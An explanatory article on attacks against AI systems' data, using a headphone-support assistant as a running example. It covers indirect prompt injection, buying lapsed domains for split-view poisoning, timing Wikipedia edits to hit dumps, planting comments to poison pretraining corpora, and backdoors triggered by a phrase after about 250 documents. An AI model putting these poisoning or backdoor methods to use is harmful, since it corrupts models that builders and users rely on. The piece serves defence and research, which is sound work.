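# Attacks on the data of AI systems: training data, fine-tuning data, retrieval corpora, embeddings and evaluation data

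## The five kinds of data and who can change each

An attack on an AI system's data alters, steals or exploits the information that people use to build, run and test the system. The attacker can do this without touching the system's code. Researchers first studied such attacks on programs that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. Large language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, have widened the range of possible attacks because they take in far more text from far more people.

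An application built on a language model typically depends on five kinds of data. Pretraining data gives the model its general abilities, and fine-tuning data adapts it to a job. A retrieval corpus is the collection of documents the application searches, and embeddings are the lists of numbers it uses to search them. People use evaluation data to judge how well the system works.

Suppose a company that sells headphones online wants a support assistant on its website. This company is the application builder. It pays to use a model from a provider, a company that trains models and offers them to others. It then fine-tunes the model on old support tickets and connects it to its help pages.

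### From web crawl to finished answer

The assistant's data begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) shows what else such data can include. For its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), its own crawler, licensed datasets, private datasets from third parties, chats from users who allow it, text generated by other models, and printed material. The text totals more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

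Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3 if p was 0.1 and about 0.1 if p was 0.9. The software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true or who wrote it, so a page with a false claim about a headphone brand changes the parameters just as a correct page does, unless the provider filtered it out beforehand.

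Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The provider does some of it before anyone else sees the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual sequence as training on large amounts of raw, low-quality internet text, then on small, careful sets of ideal answers, then on human comparisons of answers. The headphone company adds its own round. It might take 5,000 closed tickets, pair each customer's question with the reply that solved the problem, and train the model to produce similar replies.

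That teaches the assistant a tone and some habits, but it is a clumsy way to keep it up to date on the returns policy. So the company also uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means looking up passages first and giving them to the model along with the question. Its software cuts the help pages into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. Cutting is partly a necessity: the documentation from Microsoft for its hosted OpenAI models gives a limit of 8,192 tokens per text for one embedding model. Texts of similar meaning get similar lists. When a customer asks whether she can return earbuds she has already opened, the software embeds her question too and compares it with every stored passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

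similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's list, d is a passage's list, q · d is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. A value near 1 means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The software combines the few highest-scoring passages with the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the customer's question into one text. The model continues that text token by token, and the continuation is the answer she sees.

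The company evaluates its assistant before release and, if it is well run, again after every change. Someone writes test questions with reference answers, and a grader, who may be a person or a second model, scores the assistant's answers. The company probably chose its model using public benchmarks, or leaderboards where visitors vote for the better of two answers. The questions, reference answers, graders and votes all count as evaluation data.

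### Data plane and control plane

Engineers borrowed the terms "control plane" and "data plane" from computer networking to separate material from the machinery that governs it. In *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), the control plane decides how network devices should forward packets and sends them those decisions. The forwarding plane, widely known as the data plane, handles the packets accordingly.

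AI has no agreed distinction between a control plane and a data plane. In Microsoft's documentation, customers create resources and deploy models in the control plane and run the models in the data plane. An older version, the *Azure OpenAI Service REST API reference*, also puts fine-tuning and file uploads in the data plane. In *Stay in control as agents become part of everyday work*, Microsoft uses "control plane" for a registry and monitoring console it sells for AI agents (models that act through software tools). Pupneja's *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing* uses "control plane" for the actions an agent can authorise and "data plane" for the content it processes. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), the control plane is ordinary program code that enforces permissions around a model. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) contrasts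 the control plane with a "probabilistic plane", meaning the model, rather than with data.

Separating the data plane from the control plane is useful for analyzing attacks on data. The data plane is the data an AI system learns from, looks up or is tested on. The control plane is the settings, code and permissions that govern it. These determine, for example, who may edit a help page, how many passages the search returns and whether the assistant may issue a refund.

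A router can keep instructions separate from data because it forwards the text inside an ordinary packet without acting on it. This separation is less reliable in a language model, where the system prompt, help pages and customer's question arrive as a single sequence of tokens. All of them go through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network through which tokens influence one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) notes that this mechanism has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Text that the company meant as reference material can therefore work as a command. Planting such a command in content that the model reads while doing a task for someone else is called indirect prompt injection.

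NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and careless software runs them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can never become a command. David C argues that prompts may never have an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far.

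A further difficulty comes from what users want, not from a programming mistake. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares language models with the old telephone network, which carried control signals and voices on the same line, but adds that users want a model to change its behaviour according to what it reads. For example, a help page stating that large refunds need a supervisor's approval should change what the assistant does. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) points to failures that involve no attacker, caused by harmless leftovers that look like instructions, such as to-do notes and formatting hints.

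*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine leading models and found none that reliably separated instructions from data. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message did not solve the problem, and neither did fine-tuning, at least without making the model much less useful. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) studied only one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is small and not recent. It measured the distance between the model's internal representations of instruction text and user text. The distance rose from about 0.61 at the first layer to about 0.91 at layer 8, then shrank steadily towards the output. So the model formed a partial distinction, then lost some of it before the layers that matter most for the answer.

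*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) measured how often models follow an operator's instruction (in the running example, the company's) over conflicting ones, using 50 scenarios. On gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models, the operator's instruction won 76 to 85% of the time when the instructions appeared alone, but only 46 to 70% in a realistic context with a longer operator prompt, a file and a page of saved notes. On Qwen 3.5 with reasoning switched off, the realistic context lowered this rate at four of seven model sizes, by more than 30 points at two of them, though it sometimes raised the rate where it started low. The realistic versions were also longer and sometimes mentioned approvals, so realism alone may not explain the drop. Training has given these models a preference for the operator's instructions, but they follow it too inconsistently for it to serve as an access control.

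Researchers are trying to build a firmer boundary between instructions and data. LLMON trains models to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call, and *ASIDE* (2025) marks data tokens by rotating their embeddings inside the model. Until such a method proves dependable, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) is right to treat delimiters and role labels as good practice but not as a hard security boundary.

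### Cases on the border

A customer's prompt is data in the everyday sense, and Microsoft's scheme would send it through the data plane. But it belongs to none of the five kinds during the conversation, because the assistant does not learn from it, look it up or get tested on it. That changes once somebody stores it. According to Anthropic's summary, chats may be used for training when users allow it or send feedback, and a prompt used this way becomes training data. The system prompt appears alongside the customer's question, but it belongs to the control plane because the builder writes it to govern the assistant.

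Saved memory is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant keeps notes between conversations and writes down that a customer prefers email. When it looks up the note next month, it is using memory as a small retrieval corpus, one that the model wrote at the prompting of whoever was chatting. If the assistant instead writes down that the customer gets refunds without a receipt, the note works as a permission that no one with authority over refunds granted. It makes sense to class memory with the retrieval corpus, because the assistant looks it up, and to keep real permissions in code, where notes cannot change them.

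A support ticket can be both retrieval data and fine-tuning data, and an error in it needs a different repair in each case. Suppose a customer writes that a company's earbuds are waterproof when they are not, and an employee closes the ticket without correcting it. The company indexes closed tickets, so its assistant may find this one and repeat the error to the next person who asks. Deleting the ticket from the index stops that. But if the company has also fine-tuned the model on the ticket, the error may be in the model's parameters, and deleting the document won't remove it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) shows this ordinary route as a "continuous learning" arrow from the running system back to its training data. The security firm Praetorian, in *Where AI Systems Leak Data*, lists fine-tuning sets built from real prompts and retrieved content among the places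 where sensitive data remains after its first use. The software company Red Hat warns that feedback loops can open new ways to poison a model.

### What attackers want and what they can do

Security engineers sort attacks by the property they damage. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what its owner intended, as when the assistant sends customers to a fake repair service. An attack on availability stops people from getting timely, usable answers, for example by filling the help pages with junk until the search returns nothing relevant. An attack on confidentiality reveals information to someone who should not have it, such as another customer's address from an old ticket.

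NIST uses "privacy" for that last aim and adds a fourth for generative systems, misuse enablement, in which the attacker bypasses restrictions the owner placed on the model. This can be classed under integrity, since the owner set those restrictions as an objective and the system now fails to meet it. Kiribuchi and colleagues, at Japan's AI Safety Institute, complain that NIST describes the same technique several times because it sorts attacks by aim. The criticism is fair, since a hidden instruction in a help page can serve any of these aims.

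It therefore helps to ask separately what an attacker is able to do. The most obvious ability is writing data. Poisoning means adding or changing data to make the system that uses it behave as the attacker wants. It rarely requires a stolen password. For example, every customer who opens a ticket can write to the company's ticket archive. NIST distinguishes control of training data from control of resources that a model reads while running, and also lists control of the model itself. A fine-tuning service gives a version of that last ability to anyone who may upload examples, even though it seems to belong to the control plane.

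An attacker can read data directly, by copying the ticket database or the stored embeddings, or indirectly, by asking the assistant questions until it reveals some of the data. Embeddings are lists of numbers, but they can be worth copying because a text can be reconstructed from its embedding, which is called embedding inversion. Reading can also spoil a test without anyone altering it. If test questions or answers get into the data a model trained on or can look up, which is called contamination, the score no longer measures what it should.

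NIST's list has no separate entry for timing, but timing often determines whether an attacker's other powers are useful. A false edit that lasts an hour is harmless unless a crawler or an indexing job collects it during that hour. Timing matters differently for a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The attacker plants the behaviour during training and may not supply the trigger until months later, and ordinary tests in between probably won't reveal the backdoor.

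Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker intended. They assume the attacker already has the powers the attack requires. The headphone company can learn little from a 90% success rate for an attacker who can edit any help page until it knows who can edit its own help pages.

### Who controls what

The table applies these powers to the support assistant. The times are typical ones, and a particular company's may differ.

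| Kind of data | Who writes it | Who can read it | When a change takes effect | How to undo a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who publishes on the web, licensors, some users; the provider selects | The provider; outsiders can see public pages but not the selection | When the provider trains a new model and the builder adopts it, often months later | The provider retrains or tries to unlearn; the builder can only switch models |
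| Fine-tuning data | Customers and support staff; the builder selects | The builder, and the provider if it runs the training | After the next fine-tuning run and release | Clean the examples and fine-tune again, or return to an earlier version |
| Retrieval corpus | Help-page editors; customers too, if the builder indexes tickets or a forum | The builder; customers, through the answers | At the next indexing run, from minutes to a day | Restore the page, re-index, clear saved answers |
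| Embeddings | The builder's software, from whatever text others wrote | The builder, the database host, anyone with a copy | As soon as the search uses the new index | Recompute from clean text; nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Evaluation data | The builder's testers, benchmark authors, voters on public leaderboards | The builder; everyone, if the test is public | At the next test, and then through the decision that rests on it | Correct the test and rerun it; replace leaked questions |

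Changes to a retrieval corpus take effect quickly and can be undone quickly. Changes to training data are slow to take effect and to undo, because editing the text does not change parameters already trained on it. NIST describes two kinds of machine unlearning, the removal of particular records from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains the model, either from scratch or from a point saved before the bad data was added. Approximate unlearning adjusts the parameters to cancel the records' influence, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Both methods require someone to find the bad records first, which takes provenance, a record of where data came from and who has changed it.

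A builder that selects its data may not have written all of it. The headphone company decides which tickets go into its fine-tuning set, but its customers wrote half the sentences in them. To attack that data, someone only needs to be one of the people who write the tickets.

### The part the builder cannot see

The first row of the table differs most from the rest. The provider chooses the pretraining data, and the headphone company cannot inspect it. The company can read its own tickets, compare yesterday's help pages with today's and rewrite its tests. For pretraining data, it has only what the provider publishes by choice or because the law requires it.

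Developers disclose little about their training data. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is one of the fuller documents, and it describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text in eight pages. It names the crawler and the period of crawling, and lists types of site, including technical documentation, reference sites and maths sites. It says only that the private datasets cover "diverse domains and content types". Nobody could use this summary to find out whether a given web page was included, let alone whether someone had tampered with the page first. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, on the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, listed the training data as undisclosed. Guidance from ASD's ACSC (2025), the Australian cyber security agency, and its American, British and New Zealand counterparts tells organisations to seek assurances from the developer, which they would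 have to take on trust.

Providers have commercial and legal reasons for this secrecy, and publishing the whole corpus might help attackers as well as customers. Even if a provider did publish it, a headphone company would not read all 10 trillion tokens. Downloading an open-weight model does not help much either, because the builder gets the parameters without a list of the documents used to train them.

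The builder does not fully control the data in the other rows, because it often works on the provider's machines and schedule. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to newcomers in May 2026, and from January 6, 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models. A company that discovers poisoned tickets in its fine-tuning set after that date will be unable to retrain on a cleaned set at OpenAI. It will have to drop the fine-tuned model, return to an earlier one if it kept one, or start again elsewhere.

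According to the same page, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, for instance, shuts down on December 11, 2026, and OpenAI recommends a newer model in its place. A support assistant that runs on the old version must then move to a successor, whose training corpus the company is no more able to inspect than the previous one.

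## How poisoned text gets into a training corpus

A company that builds on someone else's model cannot inspect the pretraining corpus, so it would like to know how easily an outsider could add text to it. For years, researchers mostly skipped that question, adding bad examples to a dataset themselves and measuring the effect on a model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could get such examples into a dataset, and described two methods, split-view poisoning and frontrunning, that would have worked on datasets in wide use at the time.

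### Buying an address that a dataset still lists

Many large image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of storing the images. LAION-400M, which researchers use to train models that connect pictures with text, contains about 400 million web addresses and captions. Storing and redistributing the pictures would be expensive and would raise privacy and copyright problems. To train on the dataset, researchers run a program that downloads whatever is at each address that day.

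Split-view poisoning exploits the time between when a dataset's images are indexed and when they are downloaded. Suppose the dataset lists the address and caption of a headphones photo on a small shop's website. The shop closes and its domain name expires. An attacker registers the domain and puts a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the attacker's picture with the shop's caption, although the published list has not changed. The attacker cannot edit the captions but can choose which domains to buy based on them. To make a model mistake some picture for an apple, the attacker buys domains that hosted images with captions mentioning apples, and serves that picture at each image's address.

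Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had lapsed and what they cost. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. They report that $1,000 would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, but their table covers thirteen datasets and gives minimum shares of 0.01% to 0.61%. COYO-700M's makers spent nearly a year collecting it, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

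The attack works only if people still download the old datasets, so the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, served error messages instead of pictures, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the dataset. The model they trained gave six of the ten target pictures the label the attacker wanted.

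They found no sign that anyone had actually done this. In one older dataset, a single domain had changed both its owner and its images, but the new owner was a speculator using it to show advertisements.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies, which developers use as training data. It publishes copies of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time would probably miss the copy. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker makes the edit shortly before the copying program reaches the article. The edit then stays in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later.

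The attack depends on predicting the moment, and Wikipedia's procedure was regular enough to allow that. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through its own block of articles in numerical order, and the whole job took nearly a day. An attacker could therefore estimate an article's turn from the previous copy:

t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t₀′)

Here t₀ is the time the current copying run starts, t₀′ is the time the previous run started, and t′ is the time the previous run reached the article. If the previous run reached the article on a headphone brand seven hours after starting, and the current run starts at midnight, it will reach that article at about 7 a.m. Wikipedia does not publish t′, but the public edit history narrows it down, because the copy includes some edits and misses slightly later ones.

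Carlini and colleagues could time a Wikipedia edit to within about an hour of the article being copied, and roughly 32% of reverted edits last longer than an hour. Allowing for edits reverted before the copy or made too late for it, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied.

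The researchers made no edits, and they expected bans and rate limits to keep any attacker far below these figures. Those obstacles matter much less to an attacker who wants to change only one article about one company.

### Fixes and what they cost

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any picture that does not match. Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the download tool that made about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

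One reason for the reluctance is that websites often resize and re-encode pictures, which changes their hashes just as an attack would. Conceptual Captions 3M dates from 2018 and has 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would discard 62% of the pictures still online.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would keep roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) from being copied while vandalized. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections from that day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reverted from 50% to 90%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues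 report no change to the procedure.

These remedies don't work for ordinary web pages. A crawler that visits a blog has no trusted earlier version to compare it with, and no community of editors checks the blog for vandalism.

### What happens between the crawl and the corpus

Ordinary web pages make up most of a typical corpus. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. Developers discard most of this text before training. One program extracts the main text of each page, dropping menus and other clutter, and another identifies the language. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a small trained classifier may score the rest for quality. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of pages, often by comparing their short word sequences.

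Developers designed these steps to improve training text, and any protection against poisoning is a by-product. The amount of protection depends on what the poisoned text looks like and where it appears.

### Public comments as a way in

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that requires no domain and no careful timing: the comment box under an article. Someone who wants future models to favour one headphone brand could post short questions with flattering answers under thousands of pages and wait for the crawlers. The researchers' method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that such a comment ends up in a finished corpus by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage:

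P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in a December 2025 crawl. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments in stored pages with their own comments of about 37 words each. They then processed the pages with the tools used to build Dolma 3, the corpus of the open Olmo 3 models. They did not post anything on live websites.

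Earlier work found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. At this rate, getting 250 through takes roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). The table uses a slightly more exact figure of 186,000 pages and tracks them through the stages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left, from 186,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,500 |
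| The page passes the simple rules | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 530 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the attempts fail immediately because the page has no comment section. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which a program could do easily.

The true number of attempts needed is probably higher. Graf and colleagues assumed the attacker could post on every page with comments, but in their breakdown by platform, only about 23% of these pages accept comments from people without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000, still within their range of 100,000 to 1 million. They did not model spam filters or human moderators, which exist to stop such posts. They also tested only one set of data filters, and the big developers' private ones may be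 stricter.

The paper compares 0.13% of Common Crawl with all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The 0.13% figure assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has a comment section. With 3 billion new pages a month, that would take around 100 million comments a month. An attack using 250 documents, which the paper also calculates, is the more realistic threat.

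Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their natural comments, a difference the researchers considered insignificant. The filters score each page as a whole, so a few bad sentences can pass if the article above them is decent. Deduplication had no effect, probably because it also treats each page as a whole and the articles above the comments differ. Survival did not improve significantly when the researchers had GPT-4.1 repeatedly rewrite the comments using feedback from the filters.

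This suggests treating comments separately from the rest of a page. Developers could remove them during extraction, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive crawls of a page and examine what visitors have added more closely. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast people post. Removing comments is the simplest option, but it would also remove some useful text, such as corrections and answers to technical questions.

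#### Why advertisements failed

Poisoned text seems unlikely to enter Common Crawl through advertisements, although advertising networks also let strangers put text on other people's pages and buying advertisements would be easier than evading spam filters. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run, when nearly all slots are still empty because the auctions to fill them have not yet taken place.

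They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. About 76% of the ad slots filled with frames from another site. Browsers keep the contents of these frames separate from the page to protect readers from malicious advertisements, which also keeps the advertisements out of training text. Another 5.6% of the slots contained readable text, all of it Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code rather than anything advertisers had written.

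#### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, using GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. Trigger strings for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content survived in 70%. Plain claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%.

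Rewriting therefore works well against poison that depends on odd wording, but badly against poison that consists of a statement. A good paraphrase preserves statements, and the rewriting model cannot detect that nobody tested the headphones.

#### What happened to models trained on the comments

To test whether such comments change a model, the researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with claims favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's brand than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained without these claims did so 52% to 55% of the time. With one poisoned token in every thousand, the figure rose by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size.

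The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations that teach a model to answer requests, a step called instruction tuning. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, or about 40% of the effect. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 2.6 of 19.0, or about 14%, and the 709-million-parameter model kept even less. When the poison was plain prose without question-and-answer labels, the largest model showed no measurable effect after this tuning. Each comparison used only 20 held-out statements per pair of brands, so a difference of two or three points may be chance.

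That is only moderately good news for companies that use instruction-tuned models, as nearly all do. Commercial models are hundreds of times larger than the ones tested and are tuned differently, and the experiment can't show whether the trend continues in them.

The dose also matters. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate tested, one token in 100,000, amounts to about 520,000 poisoned tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is roughly 10,000 surviving comments, not 250. That dose raised the untuned model's preference by 11.2 points, but at HALFLIFE's survival rates, an attacker would have to post around 260,000 comments to achieve it.

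### Deliberate campaigns

Some people poison training data openly, as a protest against companies that use their work without permission. Nightshade, a program for artists released in January 2024, changes pictures in ways that people hardly notice but that disrupt a model's training. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may draw something else when a user asks for a dog. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in experiments fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in five days. Later studies found that this protection weakens when developers adapt their training or enlarge the pictures first.

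Poison Fountain, which became widely known in January 2026, does something similar for text and code. Futurism, citing The Register, reported one source's claim that its members work for major American AI companies. A website owner who joins sets up the server to recognise AI crawlers and pass their requests to Poison Fountain, which generates a new page for each request. Human visitors see the normal site. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of these pages. Three people checked 322 of them and found mistakes in 68%, including code with two branches swapped and a baseball report about the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

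The researchers then searched Common Crawl's January to June 2026 crawls for the tools' output. At addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit, they found 564 distinct documents from anti-AI tools, but only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The rest came from tarpits, which generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time. All 564 documents were on three sites run by the tools' developers, and the researchers found none from an independent Poison Fountain site. They found another 4,353 documents on two sites that no Reddit post in the study had disclosed, both run by the developer of Iocaine, a tarpit. The search may have missed Poison Fountain pages on sites the researchers did not know of, but 14 documents is still very few for a project that had been running for half a year.

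Zhang and colleagues scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a filtered and published corpus, and found one tarpit page. FineWeb's crawls ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

The filters would have stopped little of Poison Fountain's code. Zhang and colleagues ran it through the rules that developers used to clean the training data of StarCoder2, an open programming model, and 93.6% passed, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Those rules check that code is well formed but don't test whether it works. However, StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the bad code to one, and another protest tool already automates that step.

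The filters of C4, an older public corpus, kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's prose. FineWeb's kept 13.0%, and those of DCLM, another public corpus, kept 0.1%. The filters removed the prose mostly because it resembles technical documentation, with many "words" that contain no letters. FineWeb's filters kept even less real technical documentation, at 0.3%. Small formatting details can also change the outcome. In a tarpit that the researchers built, 91.9% of pages passed FineWeb's filters when paragraphs ended in a full stop, and 16.4% when they did not.

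Deduplication helped only against poisoners who reused pages. One blogger's tarpit served the same few pages under many addresses, and deduplication reduced its 179 captured pages to 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain generates new text for every visitor, and all 14 of its pages were different.

### Has any of this changed a deployed model?

There is no public evidence that Nightshade or Poison Fountain has changed a commercial model. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on the output they collected. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's hopes but no successes. An effect would be hard to prove from outside, because models make mistakes anyway and providers do not publish their training data, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it seems.

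The successes that campaigners and journalists report mostly involve retrieval corpora rather than training corpora. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a group on Reddit got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website and found chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. No provider trains and releases a new model in a day, so the chatbots had almost certainly looked the page up.

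The best evidence that coordinated text has influenced commercial models through training comes from research on state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models the same questions about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese and in English, and the Chinese answers were more positive. That alone could reflect many differences between Chinese and English writing, but the models can also complete phrases from state-coordinated news articles from memory. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later found that newer models do so at substantially higher rates than those in the original study.

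The Chinese government's control of its press shows that text can influence deployed models if there is enough of it. This control is not an attack on a training corpus in the way Poison Fountain is, because its main purpose is to influence Chinese readers. In languages with little text online, a government can supply a large share of that text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web data in FineWeb.

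*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations of the Pravda network, a Russian operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than to reach readers. In response, the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filtered Russian state propaganda out of their corpus before training, which to their knowledge no other developer had done.

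## What a small amount of poisoned training text does to a model

In tests by Graf and colleagues, planted claims about brands shifted a model's preferences in general, so anyone who asked about those brands might notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In October 2025, researchers found that planting a backdoor can take far less text than had been assumed in earlier experiments.

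### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a few hundred web pages contain an odd phrase followed by gibberish. Training adjusts the model's parameters to better predict the text on these pages, which makes gibberish more likely after that phrase. Almost no other pages contain the phrase, so training on the rest of the corpus does little to reverse the adjustment.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a backdoor through the layers of Gaperon-8B. The model's developers deliberately planted this harmless backdoor during pretraining, and a nine-token phrase triggers it, making the model switch from English to French. In the first 10 to 20% of the layers, attention combines the tokens of the phrase into one signal, which the last layer turns into French words. In between, simple classifiers that read the language from the model's internal state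 still detect English, so searching the middle layers for signs of French would not reveal the backdoor.

Researchers test a backdoor with three kinds of prompt. The attack success rate here covers only prompts that contain the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce normal behaviour. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain something similar to the trigger. An attacker wants all three to be high. If the trigger for the headphone company's assistant were an invented product code, and the code also worked with two digits swapped, a customer could expose the backdoor with a typing error.

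Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that studies sometimes use "stealthiness" to mean that poisoned text is hard to detect and sometimes to mean that the attacker needs little of it. They also distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains a model on the attacker's text, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training and hands over the trained model. Someone who can only post on the web is limited to data poisoning.

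### Counting documents instead of percentages

In earlier pretraining experiments, poisoned text usually made up a fixed percentage of the corpus. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, used 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text. A common estimate for efficient training is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters would need 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to plant 260 million tokens, and even more for larger models.

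Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

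Each poisoned document opened with a passage from a real one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average −log p penalty. A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They compared the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

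With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

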